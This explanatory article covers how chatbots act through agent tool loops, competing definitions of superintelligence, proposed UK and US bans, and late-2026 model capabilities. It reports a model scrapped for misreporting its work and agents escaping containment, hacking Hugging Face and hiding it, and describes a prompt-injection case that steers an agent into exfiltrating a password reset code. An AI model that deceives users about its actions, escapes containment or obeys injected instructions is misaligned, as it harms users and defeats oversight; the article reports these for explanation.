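# Superintelligence and today's chatbots: the capabilities that would let AI act in the physical and economic world

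## Chatbots, agents and the tools they act through

Superintelligence, in the usual research sense, is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most people know AI through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which answer in conversation. Discussions of how chatbots might lead to superintelligence often focus on three capabilities: using computers and the internet, improving AI's own code, and operating robots and machinery. To follow these discussions, it helps to know how a model that produces text can do other things.

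When a cooling-water pump in a small factory starts to leak where the shaft enters the housing, someone has to work out what is wrong, get a new part and fit it. A chatbot can explain the repair, and an agent with a browser can find and order the part, but a person or a robot has to fit it.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, that predicts text. Software first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary that it comes next. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end and runs the network again. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 of these passes. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

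P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The adjustable numbers are the model's weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. They start out random. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the network over trillions of tokens of books, websites and computer code. At each position, a training program takes the probability p that the network gave to the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce a penalty, −ln p. Suppose a repair manual reads "the water is coming from the shaft seal". If the network gave "seal" a probability of 5%, the penalty is about 3.0; at 60% it is about 0.5. To reduce the penalty that much across many texts about machinery, the weights have to encode a good deal about how pumps fail.

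Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text. Given a question about a leaking pump, it may add three more questions, as a page from a repair forum would. To make the model more helpful, developers train it further on example conversations. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, human raters or a program score them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. When a program can check the result, as with arithmetic or code, developers can do this on a huge scale. Models trained this way write out long stretches of working before they answer.

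Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, describes ChatGPT as a predictor of the most likely next word and compares such tools to a fancy auto-complete. This fairly describes how ChatGPT produces text, though after reinforcement learning the probabilities favour text that scored well, which may be quite different from what a person would most likely have written. The description is not much use for judging what the text can accomplish, because the next token can be part of a command for a machine as easily as part of a sentence.

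A model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. Its information about this particular pump is in the context window, the stretch of tokens that the network can take in at one pass. The window contains the instructions, the conversation, any attached files and the model's own output so far. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* lists a default window of 500,000 tokens for one current model, GPT-6.1 Sol. At the usual rule of thumb of three quarters of an English word per token, that is about 375,000 words, enough for the pump's manual and years of maintenance logs. A product with a "memory" typically stores notes as text and puts them back into the window later.

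For its part of the repair, the chatbot only needs to answer the owner's message. The owner describes the leak and attaches a photograph of the nameplate. The chatbot identifies the mechanical seal as the likely cause and explains how to cut the power, close the valves, drain the housing and remove the old seal. If the diagnosis is wrong, the owner may notice before starting work.

### The agent loop

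An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It acts, gets the result and acts again until the task is done. The model still only produces tokens. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." Some of the tokens form a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the request.

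Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* has a very small example. The model calls a tool named get_weather with the location "San Francisco, CA", the harness returns the reading, and the model turns it into a sentence: 15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy. Ordering a pump seal takes more rounds of the same thing:

1. The harness sends the model the owner's request (find a seal for this pump and order it, for under $200) along with a list of tools. For each tool the list gives a name, a description and the form of its inputs. The code behind the tool stays out of the model's view.
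2. The model writes a tool call, perhaps `web_search {"query": "mechanical seal 25 mm shaft"}`, and stops.
3. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the context.
4. The harness sends everything back: the request, the call and the results. The model writes its next call, which might open a supplier's product page.
5. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer with no tool call in it, or until something else ends the run, such as a length limit or a refusal.

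The model carries nothing from one pass to the next except what is in the context, so the harness sends the whole record each time. A long job can fill the context window, and the harness then has to shorten the record or keep notes elsewhere. The harness adds failures to the context as well as successes, so if the first supplier is out of stock, the model can try another on its next call.

In Stone's article, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objects that babies learn by interacting with the world, while AI systems take in huge amounts of information passively, which may help explain why chatbots struggle to tell true from false. Agents, however, get feedback while they work, and some of it reaches the weights because developers now train models on records of tool use. Anthropic has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with Anthropic's published tool formats, and reports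 that Claude calls those tools more reliably and recovers from errors better than with custom tools for the same job. The same model can therefore perform better or worse depending on the harness.

A tool can be almost anything that software can run, such as a database query, a command line, a web search or a browser. Agents can also operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would, but this tends to be slower. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, the product page for its office agent, gives the order of preference as direct connections to other programs, then the browser, then the screen as a last resort.

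### Chat and delegation in one product

By late 2026, the best-known chatbots are also agents. ChatGPT has a Chat side for quick conversation and a Work side, which OpenAI describes as an agent for longer, multi-step tasks. A separate view, called Codex, is for software. GPT-6 Sol is the model behind the "GPT-6" option in Chat, and some users can also choose it in Work.

In September 2026, Anthropic began merging chat and Claude Cowork so that users no longer have to switch between them, as it announced in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*. "Every conversation starts as a chat," the Anthropic product page says, and Claude begins to open and edit files when a task requires it. Google kept a toggle between Chat and Task, but Woodward (2026), in *Put Gemini to work for you*, announced that the task mode was now free in six countries. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book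 Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) recounts an example from Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of the app. Gemini telephoned two car dealerships at once, waited on hold, booked a service appointment and put it in his calendar, all in under five minutes. Google chose this example, and it doesn't indicate how often such calls go wrong. Still, an agent can clearly reach a pump supplier that has a telephone but no web shop.

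A person doesn't have to type a request each time, either. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT Work can start a task when a new email arrives, so an emailed alert from a leak sensor could start the search for a seal. OpenAI also sells always-on agents called dots, which take on continuing responsibilities. It extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2, 2026, according to *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

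Plenty of people still only chat. Work and Cowork require a paid plan, and many questions need no action. But "chatbot" describes a way of using a model and doesn't limit what the model can do when someone connects it to tools.

### Capability, access and authority

Whether an agent gets the seal ordered depends on its capability, access and authority, which are easy to confuse. Capability is what the system can do. Access is the accounts, files, websites and machines it is connected to. Authority is what it is allowed to do with them.

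ChatGPT's cloud browser, which the agent operates on a remote computer, shows how much the first two can differ. At its launch in the summer of 2026, it could find an item in stock at a nearby store and fill in a public form to ask for a quote, but it could not sign in or pay. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the task would stop at that point. A password box is no harder to fill in than a quote form, so the limit came from the product's rules. In late August OpenAI introduced a way for the agent to use sites that need a login without revealing the password to the model, as Voorhees (2026) reported in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. Payment followed on November 13, with OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), at first only for dots belonging to US subscribers on the Pro plan. The agent could have found the pump seal and asked the price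 in July, but it could not have bought it until mid-November, and then only for those subscribers.

The wallet also shows how a user grants an agent authority. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves that one purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a token, a stand-in card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the shop nor the agent receives the real card number. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over to the agent entirely, within limits on spending, category or time. The agent would then have more authority even if the model's capabilities stayed the same.

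Websites can also block agents. Amazon stops them from buying on its platform, Constantin notes, so if the only seal in stock is on Amazon, the owner will have to order it without the agent. United Airlines said in November that it would block agents from booking tickets. Fraud systems may also decline a legitimate purchase because an agent made it.

Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* lists three modes for finer control inside a company. In Manual, Claude pauses for approval of actions. In Auto, an automated check reviews most actions, though Anthropic warns that it can miss risky ones. In Skip, nearly everything goes ahead unchecked. Users can also block a single tool, or have Claude ask before each use of it. Anthropic points out that this last setting covers only that tool, so Claude may be able to get the same information through another without asking. For example, if an owner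 requires approval for the tool that opens the purchase ledger, Claude may still be able to read a copy in the shared drive.

Strangers can also misuse an agent's authority through prompt injection, which means putting text that looks like an instruction where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. This can work because tool results enter the same context window as the owner's instructions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for a forerunner of Work, describes an agent that is looking for a restaurant and reads a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's email and send it to another site. The attack works only if the agent can both read the email and send data out, so a chatbot that can do neither could read the same comment and do no harm.

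Users may have to pay for an agent's mistakes. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* tells users that they are responsible for what the agent does during a task, including unexpected purchases.

### Fitting the part, and counting the failures

Once the seal arrives, someone has to fit it. A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model could do this. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The loop is similar to the one for ordering, since each new image shows the result of the last movement, but the requirements are very different.

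| Step | Access | Permission | Reliability | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot explains the repair | The owner's description, photographs and manual | None beyond answering | The owner can check the advice first | A phone or computer |
| Agent orders the seal | A browser, the supplier's site, a login and a means of payment | A spending limit, or approval of each purchase | Right part, size and address; a return can undo some mistakes | A computer, often a remote one |
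| Robot fits the seal | The pump room, the valves and the power switch | Leave to work on the machine and restart it | A cracked seal or a live motor has no undo button | An arm, a gripper, tools and cameras |

Reliability gets harder as jobs get longer. If an order takes 20 actions and each independently succeeds 98% of the time, the whole order succeeds 0.98²⁰ of the time, or about 67%. At 99.9% per action, the figure is 98%. Agents can do better than this when they notice and correct their mistakes, as they often can on a website. False reports make failures harder to catch. A factory whose agent reports an order it never placed may not find out until the delivery fails to arrive. OpenAI scrapped one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused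 AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

Researchers measure reliability and compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark for this case might contain 200 ordering jobs on copies of suppliers' websites, and a program would check whether the right seal went to the right address for less than the limit. The score would depend on both the model and its harness, so a better harness could raise it with the weights unchanged. The copied shops would presumably let agents in and accept their payments, so the benchmark would measure whether an agent can place an order correctly, but not whether a real shop such as Amazon would sell to it.

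## How laws, companies and researchers define superintelligence

Superintelligence has no agreed definition. Researchers usually define it by comparing a system's abilities with people's. Lawmakers in Britain and the United States have proposed bans that depend, wholly or partly, on whether a system could overpower human authorities. President Trump's administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", and several companies use the word for their own plans. A program that predicts when a factory pump will fail is superintelligence in the administration's usage but falls far short of most other definitions.

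### Comparisons with people

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good, defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine would not qualify if any person still did better in even one subject. Good based his argument for an "intelligence explosion" on the premise that designing machines is also an intellectual activity.

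Researchers usually define superintelligence as the philosopher Nick Bostrom did in *Superintelligence* (2014), as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all ...". This definition allows for a few gaps but excludes systems that are only slightly better than people. It also excludes a chess program, however well it plays, because chess is only one domain.

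Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of human thinking in just under nine hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system, and it works best on problems that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.

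To fix the leaking pump, the speed form could read the manual and every maintenance log in an instant, and the collective form could have a thousand copies each investigate a different possible cause. The quality form might design a pump that no engineer would have thought of, but all three forms would still have to wait for parts to be delivered.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches people across most cognitive tasks, is the usual name for the stage before superintelligence. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind thought a single threshold too crude, and in *Levels of AGI* (2023) they proposed five levels of performance above "no AI":

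1. Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
2. Competent: at least as good as the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
3. Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
4. Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile.
5. Superhuman: better than everyone.

The skilled adults used for comparison are people who have the skill in question, so a model that drafts contracts is compared with lawyers. Morris and colleagues grade generality separately. In 2023 they rated two narrow systems at Level 5: Stockfish, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They use the term artificial superintelligence (ASI) only for a system that reaches Level 5 across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Because physical tasks are excluded, such a system might be unable to fit a pump seal. It might also beat the best person at each task by only a small margin,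 which would be enough for Level 5 but not for Bostrom's definition.

The scale is easier to use than the older definitions because a researcher can, in principle, choose tasks, recruit skilled people and compare their scores with the system's. But the result depends heavily on which tasks are chosen, and someone has to decide how many a "general" system may fail. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool to an agent that acts by itself, so a system can be very capable while its users give it little authority.

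Companies developing AGI have sometimes defined it by more than ability, for example by including autonomy. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This presumably includes physical work, since people are paid to do it. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI also had an internal scale of five stages: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. These stages describe kinds of work, and the last is AI that can do the work of a whole organization.

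Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI". His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and has all the tools of a remote worker, including a keyboard, a mouse and the internet. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. An equally clever model that could only chat would not fit this description.

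In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, who included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers would proceed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition. Prosecutors would need to know how much "significantly" is to enforce such a prohibition, though people can sign the statement without settling that.

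### One person or everyone combined

"All humans" could mean each human separately or all of them working together, and people on AI forums argue over which of these a superintelligence must be smarter than. In March 2024, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, predicted that AI would become smarter than any single human first and smarter than all humans combined some years later.

If a definition compares AI with individual people, researchers can test a system against the leading experts, one field at a time. The standard is also demanding, because nobody is a leading expert in every field. Even a system at the 90th percentile in all of them would be unlike any person who has ever lived.

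The argument for the stricter meaning is that people achieve most things by cooperating. No one person could make even the cooling-water pump and its electric motor from ore. A system cleverer than every individual might still lose to a large company or an army. But nobody has a test for the intelligence of humanity as a whole, so it will be hard to tell when AI meets this definition.

Whether an AI counts as superintelligent also depends on whether a definition considers a single copy or all copies together. Suppose a company runs ten million copies of a model, each as good as one skilled researcher and ten times as fast. It would have the labour of up to 100 million researchers, far more than the world has, even though no copy would be smarter than a person. The real gain would be smaller, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and some research has to wait for experiments.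 Together, the copies could still qualify as Bostrom's collective superintelligence, even though a single copy would fail a test that compared it with one expert.

### What "superhuman" leaves out

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the comparison between AI and humans. In *The Danger of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she argues that people can call a machine "superhuman" only by reducing the idea of a human to someone who performs tasks efficiently. This leaves out experience, care for others and moral responsibility. Vallor worries that people who accept this measure will come to value themselves and each other by it, and will more readily hand over decisions they ought to make themselves.

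For example, the engineer who signs off on the pump repair is responsible if the pump later hurts someone. An AI could diagnose leaks better than any engineer but be unable to take on that responsibility, and a test of diagnostic accuracy wouldn't reveal this.

Vallor's objection works well against the word "superhuman" and against OpenAI's use of economically valuable work as the yardstick. It is weaker against warnings about superintelligence, because Bostrom's definition concerns cognitive performance, and a system with no capacity for friendship could still break into a bank. Bostrom's earlier definition, in the 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also included general wisdom and social skills. These are much harder to score than chess or mathematics, so developers who rely on benchmarks are likely to announce superintelligence without having tested for them.

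### The UK bill's test of power

The non-profit ControlAI, which warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, drafted a bill that avoids comparing AI with people. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in the UK Parliament as a private members' bill. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an artificial superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously harm the country's security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The bill defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify.

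A system could therefore surpass every living mathematician and remain legal if it had no means of defeating the authorities. A system that could only hack would count as superintelligent if it could hack well enough. The definition covers what a system can do, whatever its developers or users intend.

This fits the danger that ControlAI has in mind better than a comparison with people does. It is also very hard to test, because nobody can safely let a system try to overpower the police. The bill deals with this by restricting capabilities that might come earlier, which it calls precursor skills. The minister in charge would have to list at least four:

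- Cybersecurity attack: getting into computer systems or networks without authorisation.
- Human manipulation: persuading or deceiving people into actions that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm, or that materially endanger public health, public safety or national security.
- Financial resource acquisition: obtaining or directing money, credit or business activity, enough to acquire infrastructure, services, staff or other resources.
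- High-risk technology development: designing, making, modifying or buying dangerous technology, such as biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, or robots and vehicles that can physically hurt people.

Each skill counts only if the system can exercise it independently. The bill still treats a system as independent if human involvement is "nominal or perfunctory" or if people only supply access or carry out the system's directions. For example, a system would still count as independent if a person typed in the password and clicked "approve" without reading.

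Read literally, the draft's financial skill might cover even small purchases, such as an agent ordering a $200 pump seal on its own, since a seal is presumably a resource. But the draft lets ministers set thresholds for when an improvement in a skill is "material", and a sensible minister would presumably set this one well above $200.

ControlAI's bill treats AI research separately, as a "precursor accelerant", meaning a goal that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The minister must list only one accelerant, automated AI research and development, which covers AI systems that carry out a substantial part of the work of improving AI with "material autonomy". The bill's examples include choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, generating training data, changing reward mechanisms, running whole research projects and designing or manufacturing chips.

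Material autonomy means that the AI determines or materially influences the goals or methods, and that no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. The subsection of the draft that defines the term mistakenly refers to itself. A company might escape the ban by having an employee approve every stage. ControlAI closed this loophole for the four skills with the wording about perfunctory involvement, but the definition of material autonomy has no similar wording.

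Anyone who intentionally pursues automated AI research could go to prison for life, as could anyone who deliberately tries to make a model materially better at one of the four skills. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Good intentions are no defence, so a security firm that trained a model to break into networks could be convicted even if it proved that its purpose was to find the weak points before criminals did.

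Reckless development is also an offence. If a developer's work has materially improved a precursor skill, a court would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence. A prosecutor would still have to show that the developer failed to consider the risk properly or unreasonably went ahead. In practice, companies would need to worry more about the four skills and the accelerant than about the definition of superintelligence.

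### The Sanders-Casar bill

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. It would outlaw any AI system that met either of two tests, one comparing the system with people and the other based on its power. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text had not yet been released. Sanders' announcement cited a recent incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. According to Axios, they hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment and tried to hide what they had done.

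The wording changed during September. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from September 3, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system whose cognitive abilities "match or exceed" those of people across "a broad range of domains or tasks". By the usual terminology, a system that only matches people is AGI, so this version would have banned AGI as well. A press release from Sanders' office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, instead uses the phrase "surpass human intelligence" and adds systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" to the ban.

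Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill itself on September 23. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the human-performance test as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and an Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), also use the verb "exceeds". On these accounts, a system that merely equals people would no longer be a superintelligence. A superintelligence would also have to outperform people in most domains, whereas a "broad range" could be much less than half of them.

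The September 3 summary also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the human level. This could matter a lot, because a model that falls short of that level by itself might reach it with a better harness. The short descriptions of the bill in news reports omit this phrase.

It is also unclear which humans AI is being compared with. A system may write better than the average adult but worse than the average novelist, and getting from the first standard to the second could take years of AI progress. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying a group of people and a percentile within it.

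The test of power changed less. In the summary, it covered systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". By September 23, the reports gave the wording as "destruction or disempowerment". Taken alone, the disempowerment of humanity is a much stricter test than any in the UK bill, under which a threat to one country's security is enough. But the summary's wording also includes undermining the US government, which is a much lower bar, and people might disagree about whether, for example, a system that could run an effective disinformation campaign would meet it.

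The American bill has early signs of its own, which it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, they include the capacity to:

- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

Casar presented these traits to reporters as grounds for a ban. In Stan's account of the sponsors' section-by-section summary, a system's ability to change its own functions is a warning sign, which sounds milder. The difference matters because the traits are broad. An agent that rewrites part of its own harness might be modifying its functions even though its weights stay fixed, and a model that bluffs in poker is deceiving humans.

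*Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. If so, the definition of superintelligence might hardly matter, because the precursor list could make a system illegal long before it exceeded people at most things. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and the objection is weaker if the traits only trigger closer supervision.

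The bill's temporary pause uses another measure. Stan explains that it applies to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (individual calculations). A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 317 years to do this many, so a developer might run 10,000 such chips for 12 days. An inspector can check the number of operations far more easily than a claim about human cognition. However, this number only measures the computing used to train a model, and developers can get more ability from the same amount of computing as training methods improve.

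### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", Roll Call reported. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" got 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

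The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), signed on September 29 as Executive Order 14434, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term.

The order sets no minimum level of ability. As the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order uses the definition of AI in a federal statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). That definition covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. It easily includes both spam filters and programs that predict bearing failures from a pump's vibrations.

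The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a definition of SI for Congress, including any change to the statutory definition of AI. The deadline fell on November 28, 2026. Any proposal would not change the law until Congress passed it.

Officials quickly adopted the new name. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary AI standards, announced that it was updating its communications. In *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, Carter (2026) reported in early October on a new government body whose members include Vice President JD Vance. In *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, Compton (2026) reported that technology executives had also signed an accord on SI on the day of the order. None of these uses of the name implies that the AI outperforms any person at any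 task.

The change in terminology is mostly a nuisance for lawyers. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey describes it as a terminology challenge for companies' AI governance programs, with the legal definitions unchanged for now. Wiley's lawyers point out that federal wording may diverge from state laws and international standards. For example, a firm that sells pump-monitoring software to the government could find its product called "SI" in the invitation to bid and "AI" in the statute. Everyone else risks misunderstanding the term, because within a single week two lawmakers proposed to ban superintelligence and the president gave the name to technology that agencies already use.

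Companies tend to add an adjective to "superintelligence". In a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described AI that helps each person pursue their own goals, and contrasted this with directing superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work. "Personal" refers to who would direct the AI. Zuckerberg did not specify how capable the AI would have to be to qualify, so Meta could apply the phrase to an ordinary assistant.

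Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* in November 2025. He described very advanced AI that always serves people, stays within limits and tends to specialise in particular problems, such as those in medicine. A system that diagnosed illness better than any doctor would be at Level 5 for a narrow task on Morris and colleagues' scale, but Bostrom would not call it superintelligence. Microsoft could therefore announce a "medical superintelligence" while claiming far less than the word suggests.

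### The definitions compared

Two imaginary systems show how the definitions differ. One is a chess program that no person can beat. The other can only hack, but well enough to paralyse the British government.

| Definition | What makes a system superintelligent | The chess program | The hacking system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 ("ultraintelligent") | Far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities | No | No |
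| Bostrom, 2014 | Greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains | No | No |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Outperforms everyone across a wide range of non-physical tasks | No | No |
| October 2025 statement | Significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No | No |
| UK bill, in ControlAI's text | Can seriously damage UK security by defeating human authorities | No | Yes |
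| US bill, human performance, September 3 summary by Sanders and Casar | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks | No | No |
| US bill, human performance, September 23 text as Stan describes it | Exceeds people in most domains or tasks | No | No |
| US bill, test of power | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | No | Only if paralysing one government is enough |
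| Executive Order 14434 | Meets the existing legal definition of AI | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, "personal superintelligence" | Helps individuals pursue their own goals; no stated threshold | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft, "humanist superintelligence" | Very advanced, serves people and stays within limits; no stated threshold | Unclear | No, because it would not serve people |

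## How far today's assistants meet those definitions

The strongest AI models open to the public in late 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They count as superintelligence under the White House's executive order, which covers any AI, but not in the usual research sense. They outperform leading experts at some kinds of mathematics and physics. Their ordinary office work can still fall short of what an employer would accept, and they don't learn from a job as a new employee does. Whether they meet several other definitions, including parts of the American bill, depends on which people and tasks count.

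### Mathematics and physics

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in finite time under the equations that describe fluids. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents solved this problem and the "dying percolation conjecture", which is about random networks. The percolation proof has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In some recent cases the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical expertise, so the key ideas are unlikely to have come from them.

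An OpenAI system also proved a major result about Yang-Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics. Physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of the proof, according to Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*. Progress in mathematics has been quick. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10% of the problems in the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. Claude Fable 5, released in June, solved 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

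A fixed set of problems shows how often a model fails. Famous proofs don't show this because they are selected successes. To build their test, TheoPhysEval, Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished calculations from experts in different areas of theoretical physics. A world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less. The team asked for numerical answers that a program could grade and nobody could easily guess.

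Five agents each attempted the whole set twice, once with web access and once without, and received no hints. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, got 49 right with the web and 46 without it, at an average cost of under $3 a problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 both times. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. The only problem that no agent solved required finding an equation that would produce a given curve.

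This is good evidence that the best agents can do specialist calculations as well as specialists can, in more areas than any one physicist knows. But no physicist sat the same test, so the comparison with people rests on estimates. With only one run of 50 problems, 49 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%. Some contributors had also used AI tools on their problems, so the team could not rule out leaks.

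The problems were "turn-the-crank" exercises, in which a physicist applies known methods to a new case. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents are much worse at deciding what is worth calculating. When a problem turns out to be too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is just as interesting, but agents seldom manage this. The team has not measured this weakness and says that other researchers' experiences may differ.

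Faulty answer keys are a wider problem. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts regrade leading physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* They found faulty evaluations and models that already scored close to the maximum. Such a benchmark can understate a strong model's ability and can no longer separate the best models from each other.

### One score for many benchmarks

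The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a statistical model to assign each AI model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, choosing values that fit the known results. This lets Epoch compare AI models tested on different benchmarks. The scale's numbers are arbitrary, like degrees on a thermometer. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

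Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI estimated that the top score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before they answer. One of those models, o1-mini, scored 137, so growth at that rate would have brought the top score to about 167 by November 2026. Fable 5.2 scored about seven points higher, but one model isn't enough to show that progress has sped up.

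The index has no mark for an average adult or a leading expert, so a score of 174 cannot show whether a model meets any definition that compares AI with people. It is also unclear how much better a model with 24 more points is. A forum essay, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how much they differ. Near some thresholds, a small increase in score might reflect a huge increase in what the model can do.

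The recent speed-up may also be narrower than a general index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found it mainly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard for an employee. One research group's tasks are a small sample of the world's work, but they consist of the kind of reading, analysis and writing that language models ought to be good at.

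### Ten abilities, and the trouble with memory

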